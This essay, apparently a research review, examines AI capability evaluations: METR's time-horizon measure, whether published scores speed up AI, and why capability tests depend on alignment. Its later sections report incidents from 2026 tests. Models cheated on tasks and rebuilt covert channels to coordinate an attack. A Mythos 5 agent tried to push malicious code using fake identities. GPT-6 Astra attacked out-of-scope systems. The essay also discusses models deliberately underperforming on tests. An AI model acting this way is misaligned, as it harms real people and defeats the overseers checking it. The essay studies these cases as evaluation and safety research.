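Christiano's reasons for the prediction have held up less well. Developers now train agents on whole tasks. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent before Wallace and colleagues rewarded it for solving hacking puzzles, and a solved puzzle is the kind of measurable goal Christiano thought agents could do without. He had said his argument hardly applied to systems optimized end to end, but evaluators now test many agents trained this way. He also expected people could build capable agents from weaker models by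 dividing tasks into parts that humans understand. But METR's simple loop did as well with Opus 4.5 as the more complicated Claude Code, though Starace found that structured scaffolds helped Claude models on harder questions.

Without this prediction, there is much less reason to think that faster progress on agents improves safety, but the case for telling people what agents can do may be even stronger. Christiano allowed that agents might pose new risks as large as the existing ones, and said if so, he would be even more eager to explore them early.

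### What evaluators withhold

ARC Evals was more cautious about publishing than Christiano. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any in-depth discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually be considerably more open.

ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains this caution. ARC Evals feared that its experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its full methods "could make it easier to develop capabilities that cause harm". It committed to imposing risks on society only if they were small compared with those AI developers impose and brought proportionate benefits. The requirement of proportionate benefits is important because the comparison with developers is lenient by itself, since it allows evaluators to take more risk as developers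 take more.

ARC Evals appointed the committee to advise it on the decisions and activities with the most potential for catastrophe. The committee has no legal power over ARC Evals, but may criticise it publicly if it believes ARC Evals has failed in its responsibility. Because ARC Evals' work depends on public trust, this gives the committee some influence, provided its members see enough of the unpublished work to know when to object.

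By March 2024 the organisation, now METR, was publishing the code of its two simplest agents. OpenAI was more restrictive when it fine-tuned gpt-oss specifically for biology and cyber-attack. Wallace and colleagues published the results and a general description of their method, but withheld the finer details and the weights of the retrained models. This lets evaluators report how much elicitation adds without helping others to repeat it. But when a score is low, outsiders who cannot see the full method struggle to tell whether the model was weak or the testers did not try hard enough.

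## Whether published evaluations become targets

A published score can affect what developers do even if the evaluator withholds the details of the method. Once an evaluator publishes a test, developers can train their models on its tasks or on similar ones. They can also use the score to choose between ways of building a model, or advertise it when they release one. Investors who see the score may put more money into AI. Any of these could speed up AI, but each needs its own evidence, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another, since keeping the tasks secret, for example, does not affect investors who look only at the results.

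METR's time horizon is the best case to examine because it has attracted so much attention, but it is only partly a dangerous capability evaluation. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the results to judge, among other things, whether a model could automate AI research. Companies sell models for much of the same work, so developers have more reason to pursue a long time horizon than a high score in a trial with novices in a biology laboratory. Evidence about METR's measure therefore probably overstates how much dangerous capability evaluations in general become targets.

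### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones is an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. The team paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

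Success probability = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives each model its own *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and, for illustration, a *β* of 0.7. Solving σ(*x*) = 0.8 for its 80% horizon gives *x* = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so 60 minutes has to be halved 1.98 times, which leaves about 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports very similar METR estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

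| Task length for a human | Predicted success with *h* = 60 minutes | Predicted success with *h* = 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

Doubling the horizon raises the model's chance of completing a one-hour task from 50% to 67%. That is a real improvement, but it sounds smaller than "twice as long".

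The 80% figure is also less informative than it looks. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors said that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Because the curve has only two parameters, a model that improves on very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon. The author also warned that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by human working time, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than humans do.

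Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. They were more confident in this trend than in any single model's horizon, because a task set that is too easy or too hard tends to shift all the estimates together.

### Models near the top of the scale

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. In January 2026, it expanded the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The following month it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some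 of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few left that could show its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than it had in any public model it had tested with the same simple agent software. By cheating, it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. The estimated horizon depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

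| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that it most needed. METR did not consider any of the three resulting values a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

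METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

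### Training on the tasks

Training on a published test's tasks is the most direct of the four ways the test might speed up AI. *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could do it. In 2025, the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, but METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. A public paper describes the topic of each, and most are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A developer could pay a data company for many similar tasks and train on those. Because there are so few tasks in the range, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon.

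The post also suggests that a developer's choice of training topics has already affected a score, in this case by lowering it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly hacking contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models to hack. If so, caution about one hazard made the model look less capable in general. This is a guess, though, and with six tasks the result could be chance.

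The post says that OpenAI openly trained its Codex models for both cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work, but it does not accuse any company of training for the graph, and companies have other reasons to want those skills. This supports the claim that METR's scores overstate what models can do elsewhere, because METR tests the skills that developers work on most, but it does not show that developers chose them because METR tests them.

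Kwa and colleagues have some evidence that models were not simply repeating answers they had seen. They tested models on a small set of changes to METR's own internal code, which could not have been in the training data. The code's maintainers made these changes 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. The models did about as well as their time horizons would predict when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse when it was based on the maintainers' times. The sample was small and the models date from early 2025, so this is weak evidence about current models.

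Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* why evaluations in general risk becoming targets. If an evaluator specifies a task precisely enough for a computer to score, a developer can use the same score as a reward in training. Some evaluation platforms also serve as training platforms. Questions from prominent benchmarks also often leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases.

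SWE-bench Verified, which tests general coding rather than a hazard, shows how hard it can be to recognize such an effect from scores alone. Its tasks come from large public software projects, so models may well have trained on the same code. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. Models that had learned the answers might produce a rise like this. But Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the benchmark's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Annotators underestimated the times for the easiest tasks, which makes weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep.

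Faulty tasks can also distort a score even if no developer trained on them. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get the points without doing the work. If a developer trained on that last kind of task, its model might learn to cheat. METR notes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's record does not show that OpenAI trained it on METR's tasks.

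Training on an evaluator's tasks speeds up AI only if the model learns something useful from them. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a model that always guesses when unsure scores better on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing makes it worse at helping doctors decide, so a developer who pursues that score wastes effort. Realistic tasks would teach a model more, and evaluators want them. But a METR author writing about the measure's limitations observes that, to avoid overestimating real performance, evaluators would have to build more realistic training environments than the developers do, "which is hard". If evaluators usually fall short of this, their tasks will add little to what developers already have.

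On tests of hazardous knowledge, a developer who wants a reassuring score may instead train the model to do worse.

### Steering development by the score

A developer could also use a time horizon without training on any of METR's tasks. It might compare two training methods, keep the one that gives the longer horizon and assign more engineers to whatever seems to hold the model back. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* states that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". That would be important evidence, but the article cites no decision at either company that depended on the score. Competition to build the best agent would produce the same rising scores.

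METR's measurements are poorly suited to guiding day-to-day development. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR publishes a result only after the model is public, sometimes long after, and it skips some models. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result came too late to influence that model's training. A developer that wanted to use time horizon to guide development would probably need its own copy of the test or a good substitute. A substitute is easy enough to build, since METR has published its formula and general method.

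The history of AI benchmarks supports this concern more than anything known about METR does. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits shared benchmarks with much of AI's practical success over the past 50 years. A common test lets many research groups work on the same problem and see immediately whose method is better. If Donoho is right, good public tests have sped up AI before, and evaluators who build one should expect it to do the same. The effect should be weaker for groups that already have many ways to compare their models, as the leading developers do.

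### Advertising and investment

A score can serve as advertising as long as people notice it. Kapoor and colleagues report that industry leaders, safety organizations and policy analysts have widely cited METR's graph as evidence of rapid growth in capabilities. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it. Neither source shows that a developer released a model earlier, or sold more of it, because of its time horizon. METR often publishes a model's time horizon after the launch, when the company has already announced the model with scores it chose itself.

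METR's report gives time horizons of both 11 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company's marketing department could quote 270 hours while its safety team quoted 11. METR stated plainly that it trusted neither figure, but people can easily leave out that caveat when they repost a number.

There is better evidence that investors follow evaluation results. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, called the performance of agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's tracking of it. Using the seven-month doubling time, they projected that agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. METR's measure supports very little of this. It contains no tasks that take a person a year, and METR's author considers speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", because nobody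 has defined what such a task would be like. It is unclear, for instance, whether the model would get regular feedback from a manager, as a human employee would. Grady and Huang also wrote about reliable work, whereas the usual time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time.

The Indian Express article reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". It does not show how much of this they would have spent without the chart. In *How to game the METR plot*, the author also suspects that the graph has influenced significant investment decisions, but admits to never having been in the relevant boardrooms.

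METR's choice of unit may matter here as much as its results. A commenter on that post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, about 66%. Expressed as time horizons, the same results make Opus 4.5 about twice as good as GPT-5 and three times as good as o3. The commenter imagined a sceptic describing the raw scores as a year of enormous spending that bought another 10%. Both presentations are accurate, but investors are much more likely to get excited about the tripling. METR chose the time scale because it wanted a unit that still means something when a benchmark becomes too easy, not because it wanted to impress investors. Human working time is also easier to understand than a percentage of an arbitrary set of tasks.

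METR has also published findings that would discourage an investor. In a randomized trial in 2025, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sceptics took this as proof that the AI coding boom was mostly hype, although METR later estimated that the tools had come to speed developers up by about 20%. An organization that publishes whatever it finds will sometimes reduce enthusiasm as well as increase it, but the trial never became nearly as famous as the graph.

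Critics also give investors reasons for doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on the day of METR's November update, Naam argued from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks models can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He reports that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to evaluators choosing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. The gap might also be a sign that developers had trained for the benchmarks, but Naam's explanation is simpler.

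### The comparison with Moore's law

In 2026, someone who had built one of METR's tasks made a broader argument against publication. The evaluator argued that people should ask who uses information about general capabilities before they produce it. In their view, the public learns little from METR's time horizon graph, because anyone who uses AI regularly already has a fair idea of what it can do. Companies and investors gain more from it, and they profit from faster progress while everyone else bears much of the risk. The evaluator therefore thinks, but is not sure, that the graph has increased the risk of an AI catastrophe, and is now less proud of having contributed to such work.

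The argument relies on a comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who made the observation, said in 2000 that it had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies accepted it as the normal rate of progress and believed they would fall behind if they were slower, so they all invested enough to keep up. If AI companies treat METR's trend the same way, METR is helping to cause the progress it measures. This could happen even if no developer trained on the tasks or made a long time horizon an official goal.

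The evaluator objects only to some kinds of measurement and thinks highly of most of METR's other work, such as its research on how easily people can monitor a model. A poor result in that research implies that developers should make their models easier to monitor, whereas a longer time horizon doesn't imply that they should make any similar improvement. The evaluator also accepts that governments seem to learn from the graph, which is the best reason for publishing it.

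One reader replied that the graph could not have had this effect. METR released it on 19 March 2025, after developers had released the models on the original trend line, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reader added that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, do not depend on anyone's will, so the trend resembles a law of physics more than Moore's law. The reader thought the graph had been useful because it gave *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, a trend to extrapolate.

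The reader's point about timing can be tested against METR's January 2026 estimates. The horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 117 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days. Progress was therefore about as fast in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet as in the 16 months before it, with no sign that publication made a difference. Three models with wide confidence intervals are weak evidence, however, and METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected its estimates. The February 2026 estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would imply faster growth, but its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so, as Lee notes, nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real.

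This counts against the idea that the graph quickly sped up AI. It is weaker evidence against the comparison with Moore's law, because according to Moore, belief in the trend keeps progress going at its existing rate without necessarily speeding it up. Money that investors committed in 2025 may also take years to produce data centres and then models. To show that the graph mattered, someone would have to show that progress would have slowed without it.

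Scaling laws do not settle the matter either. They describe how much a model improves with more computation, but people decide how much computation to buy. If the graph persuaded investors to pay for more computation, it would have contributed to the improvement that the scaling laws explain.

The evaluator's argument also has a weakness. If ordinary users can already tell what AI systems can do, so can professional investors, who see companies' revenue as well. The graph would then be as redundant for investors as for the public. It mainly adds information about the rate of improvement, which individual users find hard to judge and which Grady and Huang relied on. But a government deciding how soon to prepare for more capable systems needs the same information.

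### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Evaluators can limit these effects in several ways, most of which help against training on the tasks. One is to keep some tasks private. To protect its private tasks when it tests an open model, METR looks for a company that will run the model without retaining any data. METR also adjusts its agent software on a small development set before running the larger test set, to avoid tuning its methods to the final score. Li and colleagues likewise held back some biology questions to check their unlearning method.

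Keeping an evaluation private makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in it. *How to game the METR plot* used the task details METR had published to show that there were only 14 tasks of one to four hours. It also raised the suspicion that METR's logistic curve almost guaranteed an exponential trend. A METR employee fitted a different kind of curve to the data and still got an exponential, and another reader who dropped the assumption of a particular curve found much the same trend with wider margins of error. A third reader removed the shortest tasks and found that the time humans needed then explained about half of the variation in the models' average success on each task, compared with 83% before. METR's critics and defenders could run these checks because they had the data, and would have had to rely on METR's own analysis if the test had been secret.

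Evaluators can also replace tasks before developers adapt to them, but then old and new scores are no longer strictly comparable. When METR revised its test in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new tasks, so a reader who saw only those two figures might wrongly conclude that AI progress had sped up.

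Evaluators can also choose tasks that no computer can score, which makes them awkward to use in training. METR's staff had to read the evaluations that models designed for its November update. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long task in a real setting and researchers study the record of what it did. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a telephone number for Apple's review form. A developer would gain little by training a model on that one app, but other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly, and they cannot rank models from a single attempt.

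Kapoor and colleagues also delayed publication. They told Apple about the result four weeks before anyone else, because agents might soon be able to flood app stores with spam. Delay works well when someone can use the time to prepare a defence, but it is less useful against a developer who wants a training target, since the target will be just as good a month later. Time-horizon scores are usually published some time after a model's release. This makes them less useful for advertising the launch, but it also means that people outside the company start using the model before they can read the assessment.

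The most restrictive safeguard is to withhold detail about methods or results, but readers may not know whether an evaluator left out a detail to prevent harm or a developer had it removed to protect its business. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

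Even if METR kept its tasks and methods completely secret, investors would still have the graph. To prevent that, METR would have to stop publishing the scores. It could instead announce only that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, much as Shevlane and colleagues suggested developers might do among themselves. Investors would then have no curve to extrapolate, but governments would also have no warning of how soon a model might cross the next threshold.

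## How capability tests and alignment depend on each other

A finding that a model has not crossed a dangerous threshold is only as reliable as the evaluator's reasons for believing that the model did its best. A model that holds back is not trying to do what the evaluator wants, so a capability test seems to rely on a finding about alignment, which it was meant to leave aside. If so, capability evaluation and alignment research may be impossible to separate cleanly.

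### When a model fails a test

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error in software) in CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Better elicitation usually adds less, as METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggests, but testers who see a low score don't know how much ability they have missed.

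A failure can also be hard to interpret for other reasons. The Decoder reports that when a model fails in AISI's simulated networks, testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or cannot keep to a plan over a long attack. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the model's effort. Suppose testers think there is a probability *p* that a model has some ability. Let *e* be the chance that their methods would reveal the ability if the model tried its best, and *t* the chance that it does try. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failed test:

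P(model has the ability | it failed) = *p*(1 − *et*) / (1 − *pet*)

The figures below are invented for illustration, with *p* = 50%.

| Chance that the methods are good enough (*e*) | Chance that the model tries (*t*) | Chance that it has the ability despite failing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 50% |

If the model certainly tried, a failure lowers the probability that it has the dangerous capability from 50% to 9%. If there is an even chance that it didn't try, the probability only falls to 33%, even with perfect testing methods. If it certainly didn't try, the probability stays at 50%.

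A success on a capability test depends much less on the model's motives than a failure does, because a model can't succeed at a task it is unable to do. But testers still have to check that the model did the task they set, since AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that scores well by finding the answers has shown an ability, but not the one the testers were measuring. So testers have to look for a propensity to cheat even when they only want a capability score.

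How much an undiscovered ability matters depends on who might use it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities that human attackers could elicit. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers if they can fine-tune the model or test a version without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart consider finding these abilities feasible in principle, but did not think the evaluations of 2024 achieved it. If a misaligned system acts on its own, finding what human attackers could elicit is not enough, because the system might use abilities that no person had managed to elicit.

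One evaluator accepts that strict guarantees are out of reach but thinks testers could still make useful probabilistic predictions. They would record how much money, labour and computation they used for elicitation, and estimate what 10 or 100 times as much would achieve. If the upper end of the 95% range crossed a threshold, the developer would treat the model as though it had the ability. This is a sensible way to handle imperfect methods, but it doesn't address a model that deliberately underperforms, because the measurements the testers extrapolate from would also be too low.

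### Training a model on the test

In 2023, an alignment researcher explained how further training could make a capability test less dependent on the model's cooperation. Testers who use a model without further training need an independent reason to believe that it isn't trying to mislead them, and more tests of the same kind can't provide that. If they first fine-tune the model on the task, the training should correct any tendency to do badly on purpose.

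For example, testers could write questions about biological weapons, split them randomly into two sets, train the model on one and test it on the other. The researcher expected this method to remain reliable until models were well beyond human ability. If people can recognise a solution but cannot produce examples, testers can instead reward the model for successful attempts. This is less reliable because there is nothing to reward unless the model sometimes succeeds.

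The two kinds of training can also measure different abilities. A commenter gave the example of scoring three million points in the video game Q*bert. A model trained on expert human play might never master all the skills required, while one trained by reward might find a bug that gives it the points. The second result is more relevant for most threat models, since an attack can do just as much harm when its method is unusual.

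Barnett and Thiergart are less optimistic about fine-tuning because testers cannot write training examples for an ability that no human has, such as finding a type of software vulnerability that nobody has discovered.

Fine-tuning also makes a test unsuitable for measuring propensity. Once testers have trained a model to attack networks, its attacks show that it can learn to do so, but not whether it would have chosen to without the training. The researcher thought that a trustworthy alignment evaluation would probably require testers to understand the model's internal workings, and that nobody yet knew how to measure that understanding.

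This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of evaluation as separate work, since the most reliable method for one is useless for the other. But they are not fully independent. Another commenter worried that fine-tuning a sufficiently powerful model on dangerous tasks might be unsafe until people had evaluated its alignment. The researcher thought it would be safe if testers had strong reason to believe the training would work as intended, which the commenter might call an alignment finding.

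### Safe because it is incapable

ARC Evals had proposed arguing that a model was safe because it could not replicate. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments, which can form part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting). A developer might argue as follows:

1. To cause a certain harm, the model would have to break into a well-protected company network.
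2. The model cannot break into such a network.
3. The model will therefore not cause that harm, whoever uses it and whatever its goals are.

The conclusion holds whether the model is aligned, misaligned or obeying a criminal. Testers still have to establish the second step, which requires knowing that the model was trying but not what it would do with the ability.

Results on AISI's simulated network Zero Energy show how quickly such an argument can stop holding. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. A developer could have cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in support of the second step. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that those two models then broke in during all 23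 of their completed runs. A developer of either model would therefore need a different argument.

The example is limited because AISI had turned off some Windows security features and had not installed the latest updates, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. The second step is false for networks like Zero Energy, but it might still be true for better-defended ones.

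An inability argument also rules out only the specific harm it addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy, but in July it had been one of two models that acted against real people or organisations during an AISI test. Even if the argument about protected networks is sound, it does not rule out actions like those.

The researcher who wrote about fine-tuning proposed, as a simplified example, that developers run capability tests first. If they predict that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, they may train it. If it might be able to, they should not train a larger model until they have alignment evaluations good enough to show that it would not try. Capability tests would then determine when developers need alignment evidence. In 2023 the researcher thought developers could mostly rely on capability tests for the time being.

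Barnett and Thiergart doubt that capability tests can give enough warning for this scheme. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones, but the dangerous ones may appear before the next evaluation, or a single breakthrough may produce both at once. AISI's mistaken forecast for Zero Energy fits Barnett and Thiergart's view that nobody can reliably predict what a future model will do. One wrong forecast doesn't establish that, but AISI had been measuring the trend for years when it made the forecast.

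### Incidents during tests in 2026

In 2026, several capability tests revealed model propensities that the testers had not set out to measure. The best known is OpenAI's internal cyber test in July, in which models broke into Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, the warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. OpenAI had accidentally given models some impossible tasks during training, and the models used shared infrastructure to cooperate in cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

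If the timeline is right, OpenAI fixed its security flaws but not the behaviour that had exploited them. The incident also supports Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 warning that testing a finished model before release might come too late, because a powerful misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber tests, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. This is weaker evidence of misalignment than the Hugging Face attack, because a model that believes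 its instructions and attacks a real company by mistake may be trying to do what the testers want.

Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. It first scanned for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. This result is reassuring, although the search relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise the misconduct.

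AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident of AISI's own. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, and had deliberately given the models internet access, as a human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people or organisations.

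| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

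AISI accepts some responsibility. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. According to OpenAI, however, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. In some runs, the agent also misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

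AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default, and testers now have to justify it for each evaluation. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks to confirm that the intended solution works. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

### What the models were trying to do

The July transcripts did not show why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The model might have mistaken the whole internet for part of the simulation, in which case it would not count as misaligned by Christiano's definition. AISI and Anthropic investigated this separately and published their results in October.

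*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains how AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In one experiment, described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

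If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about its target, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of misalignment than the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 showed the problems most clearly.

Anthropic restarted the attack from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of these runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Every run began after the model had already got into trouble, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks people. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same point.

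The July incident also helped AISI design a new evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI put the model in a simulation and checked whether it would attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never completed one. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval.

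These percentages depend on ability as well as inclination:

Rate of completed attacks = chance of attempting one × chance of completing it once attempted

If Sol had attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those attempts, its rate would have been 6%. Astra could have reached 29% with the same number of attempts by nearly always succeeding. But AISI reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two models, so greater skill probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.5's zero is harder to interpret, partly because AISI ran it on a smaller set of tests, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions. A test for misbehaviour may give a reassuring result because the model isn't skilled enough to misbehave successfully.

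OpenAI's own evaluations ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

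Both results could be correct. Most of OpenAI's tasks were presumably ordinary programming, whereas AISI set a hacking task with the cyber classifiers switched off. Astra may misbehave less often in general but more often when it is trying to break into something, a difference that a single alignment score would not show.

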